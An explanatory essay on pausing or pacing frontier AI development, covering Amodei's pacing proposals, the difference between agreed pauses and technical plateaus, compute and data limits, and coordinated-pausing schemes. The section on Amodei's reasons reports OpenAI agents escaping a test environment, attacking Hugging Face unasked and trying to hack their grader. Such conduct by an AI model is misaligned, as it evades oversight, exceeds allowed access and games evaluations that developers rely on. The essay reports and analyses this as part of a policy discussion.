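# Uses of a Pause in Frontier AI Development, and What Labs, Users and Policymakers Owe During It

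## What a pause would stop, and how the idea reached the labs

A pause in frontier AI development is a period in which the most capable AI models stop getting more capable, or improve only within a set limit. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached, and a "lab" is a company that builds such models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known labs; Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also build large models. A pause could happen because the labs agree to one, a government orders one, or progress stalls for lack of chips, power, data or working ideas.

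For years, proposals for a pause came mostly from people outside the leading labs. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the labs had to slow down, and leading figures at three rivals endorsed it the same day. They endorsed slower progress, though, and Amodei rejects a pause.

### The stages of a model's life

Work on a new model starts with pretraining. Engineers train a neural network to predict the next fragment of text across a huge body of writing and code. After each batch, software slightly corrects the network's weights, the many adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. A large run occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months and produces a model with wide knowledge but few useful behaviours.

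Post-training turns that raw model into one that answers questions and carries out tasks. In part of this stage, the model learns to imitate good examples. A growing part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Meanwhile, staff and outside evaluators test the model for dangerous abilities, such as writing a working cyberattack, and for alignment, meaning whether it pursues what its developers and users intend.

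The lab can then use the model inside the company, which is called internal deployment, and later release it to customers. The internal use that matters most here is AI research, where labs now have models write code, run experiments and monitor the training of their successors.

A pause could stop any one of these stages while the others continued. For instance, a lab that stopped only its releases would look idle from outside while it kept improving its private models.

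The best-documented case of a partial pause took place at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. On 20 July the company discovered that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools, had compromised its research systems. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), it shut down a service used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to deploy, while other research continued. On 7 August early evidence suggested that one model, Astra, might have cyberattack abilities that the company's own rules class as critical, and OpenAI confined work on Astra to more secure systems. Over the following week the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. About 85% of the computing power this freed went to other models, so the total across the reinforcement learning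 work that OpenAI analysed barely changed. This is evidence from one week at one company, but chips are expensive, so any lab barred from using them for one purpose has an incentive to use them for another.

How much time a pause gains also depends on which stage it stops. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) compares two steps that Anthropic announced in November: a six-week delay to a pretraining run, and a 14-day wait before each new frontier model may work on improving later ones. In a model from Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, delaying the pretraining run while research continues puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of fastest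 acceleration. The model is speculative and its estimates have wide uncertainty. The reasoning behind the ranking is easier to accept than the numbers, because if AI labour drives progress, keeping new models out of research slows progress directly.

### Pause, pacing and ban

Those who call for a pause intend development to resume, either after a fixed time or once a stated condition is met. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, reproduces a comment in which Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, explains the difference by comparing AI development to a car. To pause is to "step on the brakes", and to pace is to avoid attaching a rocket engine to the car, at least until someone can switch the engine off. The distinction is blurry because a low enough limit on the rate of growth amounts to a pause.

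Few prominent proposals call for a permanent ban. More than 134,000 people have signed a 2025 statement, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, that calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They would lift the prohibition if there were strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely. US Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a law that would force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. A ban of this kind forbids a type of system, whereas a pause stops an activity, so under such a ban a lab could in principle keep improving its models up to the forbidden line.

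### From an open letter to the labs

The first call for a pause to reach a wide public was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology. The letter's signatories asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. During the pause, labs would keep making existing systems safer and more accurate, and would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The signatories said explicitly that they were not calling for a halt to AI development in general.

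When Kahn (2023) reported on the letter a week later, more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. More than 31,000 eventually signed. The leading labs did not pause, and Musk founded his own lab the same year.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because it was unclear what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a fair point about laboratory work, but it is a weaker objection to the rest of the 2023 programme. The signatories also wanted regulators, an auditing industry and rules on liability for harm, and nobody needed a stronger model to start on those.

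Labs began to take up the idea in June 2026, when Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development (quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Fortune (2026) reported the company's condition that several well-resourced labs, in several countries, would have to agree to stop on the same terms.

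The next month, employees of the frontier companies released a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) covered it on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Fist and Khan later counted more than 1,300, from every frontier company in the United States. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it.

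The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. They argued that no such tools exist and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing alone. They did not call on anyone to pause or slow down at that point. Some signatories wanted more. John Schulman, chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, hoped that labs would start designing the tools themselves before the government got involved.

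Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Amodei's essay followed at 10 a.m. on Saturday 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk replied "Dario is right" within about an hour, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed at 12:30 p.m. that the labs needed to pace the frontier, and that at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said the details still needed working through.

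Social media posts are not binding, and Berkowitz pointed out that the four had yet to show they meant the same thing by "slow". David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to begin without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the effort would look like an attempt to shape regulation in their favour. Altman went somewhat further than a general endorsement. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he said OpenAI would give outside safety evaluators continuing, employee-like access inside the company, matching the one step Anthropic had committed to on its own.

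### Amodei's two reasons

Amodei's first reason is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. In this process, called recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of the research. Amodei applies the term to everything from mundane uses that go back years, such as having a model write code to filter training data, to what he calls "full RSI", in which models build their successors, and those build theirs, with no human intervention or understanding. No AI can do this yet. He thinks full RSI may become possible soon, and that any company attempting it would be acting dangerously.

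The labs' own figures put them somewhere in between. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI's measure is narrower and easier to interpret. Its November post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that in October the company's agents finished, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 35%.

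Figures like these show that AI does a fast-growing share of the labour. It is harder to say how much faster the models improve as a result. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its activity measures, because the tasks that agents cannot do become the bottleneck and experiments need chips as well as labour. In September, people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Still, a share that doubles in seven months gives safety staff little time to adjust, and Amodei needs that part of the argument.

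His second reason is an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. During internal cybersecurity evaluations, a group of the company's agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, alongside outside reports (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). According to Platformer, two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, spent six days on the outside inquiry and produced 91 pages. OpenAI had no legal duty to let them in, and Forlini noted that the company had still left some matters undisclosed.

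Amodei points out that the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the grader scoring them. He grants that the attack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. But he fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable group with the same faults might take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Outside investigators support the account of the agents' behaviour, but the timetable is Amodei's own worry, and a reader can accept that account without accepting the timetable.

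He also doesn't treat the incident as one company's failure, since milder incidents have occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic. The agents attacked during testing, so a pause on public releases alone would not have prevented the attack.

### Why Amodei stops short of a pause

Amodei proposes pacing, in which companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He writes that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order: evaluators inside every frontier company, common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, and whatever agreement governments can reach with authoritarian states. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk of something going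 seriously wrong, if the labs spent that time on alignment.

Amodei had not changed his position on a pause by late November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

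The argument about authoritarian states counts against a pause that China's developers do not join. It is much weaker against the kind Anthropic described in June, in which labs in several countries would stop on the same terms. Opponents of that kind of pause would have to argue that such an agreement cannot be reached. The argument about authoritarian states also limits pacing, and Amodei concedes that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows.

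Critics of the November essay want the full stop. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared the September plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe course is to stop the car. After reading that Anthropic's first speed limit was a 14-day wait, he revised the 50 to 85. Lifland welcomes the wait and would like it longer, but disagrees with Amodei about the order of events. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have American labs resume only if that failed and China seemed set on racing regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

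## A pause by agreement and a pause forced by technical limits

Amodei, Häggström and Lifland disagree about how much developers should slow down, but all three treat slowing down as a choice. Progress could also stop while every lab is still trying to go faster. From outside, the two situations might look alike, since in both, no better model would become available for a long time.

In an agreed pause, the developers who could advance the frontier choose together not to, or to advance it only within a set limit, and any of them could break the agreement. In a technical plateau, developers are trying to improve frontier capabilities but can't, because they lack chips, electricity, data or working ideas. If the leading labs decided tomorrow to push ahead, their models would get better during an agreed pause, but during a plateau they would not improve until somebody removed the obstacle.

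### Five differences

Any lab able to train a stronger model can end an agreed pause for everyone by breaking it, so each party has to watch the others. A pause forced by technical limits ends only when somebody overcomes them, for example by finding a new idea or building a power station. A lab that finds a new idea may use it privately for months before its rivals notice.

The parties to an agreed pause can decide in advance when it will end, by setting a date or a test to pass. During a plateau caused by technical limits, no one knows when progress will resume, or even whether it is a plateau, because a long stall looks the same as a short one while it lasts.

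Some inputs to AI progress keep accumulating during either kind of pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which summarises a 2023 debate about pausing, describes the usual worry about an agreed pause, which is that chips keep getting faster and cheaper while labs wait, and labs then use all of that improvement at once when the pause ends. Researchers call this build-up an overhang. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, adds that algorithmic research is harder to monitor than access to chips, so any chips left outside the restrictions become more useful as algorithms improve. In a plateau, labs accumulate untested ideas if they lack chips, or chips if they lack ideas.

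An agreement binds only those who join it, and the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to comply. A plateau caused by a lack of new ideas holds back everyone at the frontier, though it doesn't stop followers from catching up. Shortages of chips or power affect labs less evenly, since a freeze on data centres in Texas does not slow a lab in China.

For safety, the biggest difference is probably how researchers spend the time. An agreed pause frees people and chips from building stronger models, and the parties can decide beforehand to put them into safety research. When technical limits force the pause, labs are still competing to build stronger models, so many of their best researchers will be working on whatever blocks progress. Safety teams benefit from more months with the same generation of models, but nobody has promised them more staff or computing power.

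### Hard cases

If chips ran short while algorithms kept improving, progress would slow but not plateau, because labs could still build better models with the chips they had. The shortage would slow the algorithms too, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where "compute" means the computing power available for research. If AI agents multiplied research labour by ten while compute stayed fixed, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. If both grew tenfold, it would be ten times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, but any model in which researchers need experiments gives a similar result.

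Some improvements would also stay hidden until the chips arrived. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods barely help in small training runs but help a great deal in large ones. In his invented example, a method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A lab short of chips might see little value in such a method, then gain a lot from it when the shortage ended.

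Labs might agree to stop just as returns from further development are falling. This is an agreed pause as long as they could still make some progress, but they give up little by stopping, so their signatures are weak evidence that they would hold back when they had more to gain from continuing. The agreement would not be seriously tested until someone found a way to make faster progress. Signing at such a moment may still be worthwhile, because labs can set up inspections and shared rules more easily while none of them has much to lose.

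A government order creates an imposed pause. As in an agreed pause, the labs are still able to advance, but they cannot lawfully end the pause themselves, and it binds equally only those within the government's reach. An order with a different purpose can also cause a plateau. State officials may block data centres to limit electricity bills, but if labs run out of power as a result, their models will stop improving despite the labs' efforts. By the test above, this is a technical plateau, even though a vote could end it.

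A pause by one lab pauses frontier development only if that lab is well ahead, because otherwise its competitors keep advancing the frontier. *Pause For Thought* describes a plan in which the leader waits until just before AI becomes dangerous and then uses its lead for safety work, so a two-year lead would allow nearly two years of that work. Current leads look much shorter. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, models whose weights anyone can download had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run is shorter than that gap, but a year's delay would exceed it.

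A halt to large pretraining runs is harder to classify, because post-training could continue. The question has practical importance because Pachocki (2026) proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that labs use pretraining loss as a shared measure for pacing. Loss measures how badly a freshly pretrained model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. As Kaplan (2026) describes the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would cross each one only once they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

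Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examined 19 openly available reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. It fitted a line using pretraining loss and release date to predict each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. With loss held constant, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If that carried over to the leading labs, a technical limit that stopped pretraining loss from falling would at most halve the speed of progress, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75% of the original speed.

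Labs under a cap would also put more effort into whatever the cap didn't restrict. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capabilities, largely because of reinforcement learning. Anthropic has raised the same problem and warned that labs could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. A halt to pretraining alone is therefore a form of pacing that labs could partly get around.

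A lab could also falsely announce a plateau, perhaps to calm regulators or make rivals relax. Outsiders could not detect this from released models alone. OpenAI's published loss record, for instance, includes an internal model that outperforms the released ones. Loss alone can also mislead, since it barely moved at OpenAI for almost three years while the company's models became far more capable. To confirm a plateau, outsiders would need to see both the loss and the capability scores of unreleased models.

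### What could bring progress to a stop

Chips are the easiest limit to measure. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. Scientific American's interview *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026. Even so, its customers wanted more.

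Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run trained models grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for their output grows about tenfold. The demand figure is based on rough proxies such as Google's traffic. If demand grows even half that fast, labs will have to choose more often between serving customers and training new models.

Efficiency would still improve during a chip shortage. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The shortage would probably lift slowly, because chip factories take years to build. A single lab could escape it much faster by serving fewer customers and using the freed chips for a training run.

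Electricity has become a political limit as well as a physical one. Huxiu's *当美国无法建设数据中心，会对AI产生怎样的冲击* (2026) reports that developers or officials cancelled at least 21 large American data-centre projects between July and early November 2026, nearly as many as in the whole of 2025. It also describes an extreme scenario in which the United States freezes every planned site not yet under construction. Sites already under construction would still open, so American capacity would level off around 2028 at 120 to 150 gigawatts, about two to two and a half times the present level.

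Even then, effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, would grow about sixfold a year instead of 12- to 15-fold. This estimate assumes that the energy efficiency of chips doubles each year and that better algorithms multiply the gain by three. It also assumes that owners keep replacing old chips and that algorithms improve just as fast with less computing power for experiments, though Tadepalli's model gives reason to doubt the assumption about algorithms. The scenario leaves out data centres abroad. A power limit caused by the grid would lift gradually, but a new law could remove a moratorium in a day, and builders could then restart projects already planned.

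A data limit could lift within months, because labs can put a new text filter or a new set of automatically graded tasks into the next training run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using many combinations of each year's best public recipe and each year's best public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Although these runs were tiny by frontier standards, the result suggests that a real end to data improvements would slow progress badly. It also shows how much labs can gain by collecting and filtering text more cleverly. Reinforcement learning provides another source of data, since a model can practise on any task that software can grade.

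Diminishing returns set in when progress continues but each step costs much more than the last. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., OpenAI, 2020) found that a tenfold increase in computing power cut loss by only about 11%. If that relationship were the only limit, labs would stop when they ran out of money, with no clear stopping point. Cheaper chips would ease the limit gradually, while a better method could change the relationship so that the same money suddenly bought much more progress.

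A plateau caused by a lack of ideas could end faster than one caused by any other limit, because an idea needs no factory and can spread through a published paper or an employee who changes jobs. Such a plateau also ends with the least warning. If chips had piled up in the meantime, the lab that found the idea could use them all at once.

### The "wall" of 2024

In November 2024, press reports described disappointing results from large new models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and many commentators concluded that AI progress had stalled. In December, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told a conference that pretraining as researchers knew it would end because there is only one internet to train on.

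Progress in capabilities then sped up. Labs used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI examined four measures and found that progress accelerated around that time on three of them. The fourth, a set of machine-learning problems that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed a steady trend. The best score on the Epoch AI capabilities index rose from about 145 in March 2025 to about 159 in March 2026.

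Still, the pessimists had noticed a real slowdown in pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's loss record as showing that pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training. One route to better models had stalled at one lab, and people mistook this for a stall in AI as a whole. Anyone who announces a plateau based on a single measure could repeat that mistake.

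### What the loss record shows

OpenAI published that record on 22 November 2026. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the measure it uses, log-perplexity. Show a model the start of a text and look up the probability it gave to the word, or fragment of a word, that actually came next. Take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, do the same for every fragment in the text, and average the results:

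log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and one that gave each 90% would score 0.11.

OpenAI tested 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Working for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a new model gives to the correct next fragment of code used to rise by about 2% a year, in relative terms, and now rises by about 17%.

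One reason for caution is that the steeper line covers less than a year. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the result, but notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the graph may not correct for the change. Another worry is that newer models train on more code, so they might look better on a test made of code than on other text. But Ivanov found that in open models it made little difference whether he measured loss on code or on web text.

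gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation that accepts the measurements. It argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research together with chips it had not been able to use well. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the line is steep partly because OpenAI was catching up, and it may flatten once the backlog is gone. The account is also the clearest recent example of how a stall can end, because OpenAI's pretraining would have looked stuck to an outsider until shortly before its largest improvement in years.

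Broader capability scores do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis for why, from a research note of 5 December. METR suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so better pretraining need not show up in the indices at once. The indices give reason to doubt that AI as a whole has become seven times faster, but they are still rising, so they are not evidence of a plateau. Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, is also still improving.

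### The case that a plateau could still come

The most prominent recent pessimists are the 12 experts who wrote the 2026 report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, under the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), they think that AI progress over the past five years came from adding ever more data and computing power, and that this method is running short of new high-quality data and has become too expensive. They find little sign of AI in economic statistics or in companies' returns, writing that "AI is not yet paying its way". Resistance to data centres is also growing. In November, American voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

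The panel expects further progress to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning rather than from sheer size. It warned that readers would find its report out of date, and 12 days after the report came out, OpenAI published evidence that pretraining had sped up.

A stronger case for a forced pause rests on spending. Epoch AI reasons that for scaling to continue, the industry's total build-out of computing power would have to accelerate. Companies already spend nearly $1 trillion a year, so this would require dramatic economic changes. If spending levels off, research slows as well. Tadepalli attributes less than half of the recent acceleration of Anthropic's research to AI itself, after accounting for the extra computing power Anthropic gave its researchers. Some of the latest gains may also be hard to repeat. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's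 Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's once, in late 2025, which would fit two labs adopting the same training method at different times.

These arguments make a marked slowdown around the end of the decade quite plausible. In the Huxiu scenario, too, the first training runs to hit the limit are those planned for 2028 to 2030, which would each need several gigawatts. None of this makes a complete stop likely, because effective compute would still grow several-fold each year even under a total freeze on new American sites.

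Other sceptics argue that benchmarks exaggerate how useful models are at work, which is easy to confuse with a claim that progress has plateaued. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares popular projections with OpenAI's and Google's own data on how long a task their models can complete with 80% reliability. The projected tasks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. This is good evidence for the sceptics' claim, but the models were still improving on OpenAI's measure between June and October 2026, though much more slowly than the projections implied.

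### The AI winters

AI research has twice lost much of its funding after disappointing its backers, and historians call these periods AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that the field had fallen far short of its promises. The council then withdrew most of its support outside a few universities. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA had funded much of the early work with few conditions, but during the 1970s it turned to projects with a direct military use and let a large speech-recognition programme lapse.

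The second winter followed a commercial boom. In the early 1980s companies bought expert systems, which applied rules collected from human specialists, and bought special computers to run them. The programs were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules did not cover. The market for the special computers collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose machines could do the same work. DARPA cut its AI spending again, and many firms closed. Researchers who stayed in the field often described their work as machine learning or informatics, because the term "artificial intelligence" put funders off.

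A few researchers kept working on neural networks throughout the long stall. In 2012, three of them at the University of Toronto trained a network on two graphics chips made for video games and won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Most of their methods dated from the 1980s. The stall ended abruptly because other people had meanwhile built cheap, powerful chips and collected more than a million labelled photographs, for reasons that had little to do with neural networks.

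A plateau today would probably not bring a third AI winter of the same kind. In the 1970s a handful of officials could end most of the funding, but today's labs have paying customers who would still want the existing models if the next ones were no better. In 2026 the programmer Simon Willison reported strong rumours that Anthropic was about to have its first profitable quarter.

But the expert-system companies had revenue too, and they failed when customers left for something cheaper that did the same job. The leading AI labs could face a similar threat in a plateau, because rivals four months behind the frontier would reach it in about four months, and the labs would then have to compete on price. *Ways to think about token pricing* already predicts that AI models will become low-margin infrastructure, and attributes the shortage of early 2026 to a single use, software development. Investors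 who funded data centres in the hope of much stronger models would have reason to stop.

If technical limits forced a pause, companies would most likely keep running models as a business but cut their budgets for speculative research, which also help fund safety teams. A plateau could therefore give safety researchers more time but reduce their number. In an agreed pause, the parties could protect safety staff as part of the deal.

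### What each kind of pause implies

| Kind of pause | Safety research | Existing models | Starting again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed pause | The parties can set aside staff and chips for it in advance | Labs can keep running and studying them if the terms allow | On a date or test that the parties choose, or when one of them defects |
| Technical plateau | More time with the same models, but no promised staff and a risk of budget cuts | Rivals catch up and prices fall | Possibly without warning, when somebody removes the obstacle |
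| Imposed pause | Depends on what the order exempts | Depends on whether the order covers deployment | When officials, legislators or courts lift the order |
| Unilateral pause | Extra time for one lab, limited by its lead | Rivals' newer models draw customers away | When the lab decides, under growing pressure from rivals |

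## How developers could agree to pause and keep to it

Any leading lab could end an agreed pause by breaking it, so the labs would need rules about when to stop and a way to check on each other. In September 2023, Alaga and Schuett at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, proposed a set of rules in *Coordinated pausing*.

The people who signed the open letter of March 2023 wanted all labs to stop at once for at least six months. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, labs stop only when somebody's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and they do so each time one fails. It has five steps:

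1. Evaluate. Lab staff or outside auditors test each frontier model for abilities such as finding security holes in software or helping to design biological weapons.
2. Pause. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops building and deploying similar models, restricts access to similar ones already in use, and publishes no related research.
3. Notify. The developer or an outside body tells the other labs, and they stop the same kinds of work.
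4. Investigate. The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Resume. Work restarts once the model reaches a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

Alaga and Schuett left open how dangerous a model must be to fail an evaluation, and how alike two models must be to count as similar. A lab that wanted to keep training would argue over these points.

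They described four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who checks on the labs and who lets them restart.

| Version | What binds the labs | Who checks | Who decides on restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | Each lab for itself |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The other labs | The labs together |
| Mutual auditor | Contracts with one outside auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
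| Required pausing | Law | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the other versions to public pressure alone, because money and prestige may matter more to a lab than criticism. A contract binds labs more firmly, but a lab could still decide to break it and pay the fine. They think a mutual auditor comes closest to being both good for society and acceptable to the labs, and that the law should eventually require pauses. Labs might also abuse the scheme. A leading lab could dishonestly trigger a pause to delay its competitors, and a lab that had fallen behind might want one to catch up.

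### What labs have adopted since 2023

Labs have adopted the steps that concern their own models. Anthropic published a policy on dangerous capabilities in the same month as the paper, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

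A lab can rewrite its promise to pause. Anthropic loosened a policy that Sarah Myers West, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, describes as a pledge to stop building models if their capabilities outran the company's ability to control them.

For a pause to be coordinated, labs would have to promise to stop work when a rival's model fails a test, and no leading lab appears to have done so. When OpenAI halted some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer of 2026, it decided on its own when to stop and when to restart.

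Some of the reasoning from 2023 is also out of date. Alaga and Schuett thought people were too worried about China catching up during a pause, partly because Chinese companies feared their government's reaction and so had less incentive to build frontier models. But in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

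### Why a lab might race even if it wants to pause

Suppose two equally capable labs must each choose between pausing and racing, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for a lab, counting profit, safety and everything else it cares about.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab pauses** | 4 | 0 |
| **Lab races** | 3 or 5 | 2 |

A joint pause is worth 4 to each lab and a joint race is worth 2, so both labs prefer the joint pause. Whether they can achieve it depends on what a lab gains by racing while its rival pauses. Let p be one lab's estimate of the probability that the other will pause.

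If racing against a paused rival pays 3, pausing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, where p is the chance that the rival pauses. Pausing is therefore better when p is above two-thirds. Two labs in this position may end up racing, even though both would rather stop, because neither trusts the other enough to risk pausing alone.

If racing against a paused rival has a payoff of 5, the expected payoff of racing is 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. This is more than 4p for every possible p, so a lab does better by racing even if it is certain that its rival will pause. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the version with a payoff of 3 a stag hunt. Labs in a stag hunt need reassurance that their rivals will pause, but the same reassurance only makes cheating more attractive in a prisoner's dilemma.

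People disagree about which of the two situations the labs are in. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argues for something like the payoff of 5. It claims that leadership in AI brings, or is at least believed to bring, such large military and business advantages that every state and company would have a strong incentive to break a moratorium.

*Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a scenario similar to the payoff of 3, in which world leaders would prefer to pause if they were confident that others were pausing too, or that they would catch cheats reasonably quickly. A working group led by the Berkeley statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday concluded that a pause of at least ten years would be feasible in that scenario. But the group assumed this preference, so its conclusion is not evidence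 that real leaders have it, let alone that labs do.

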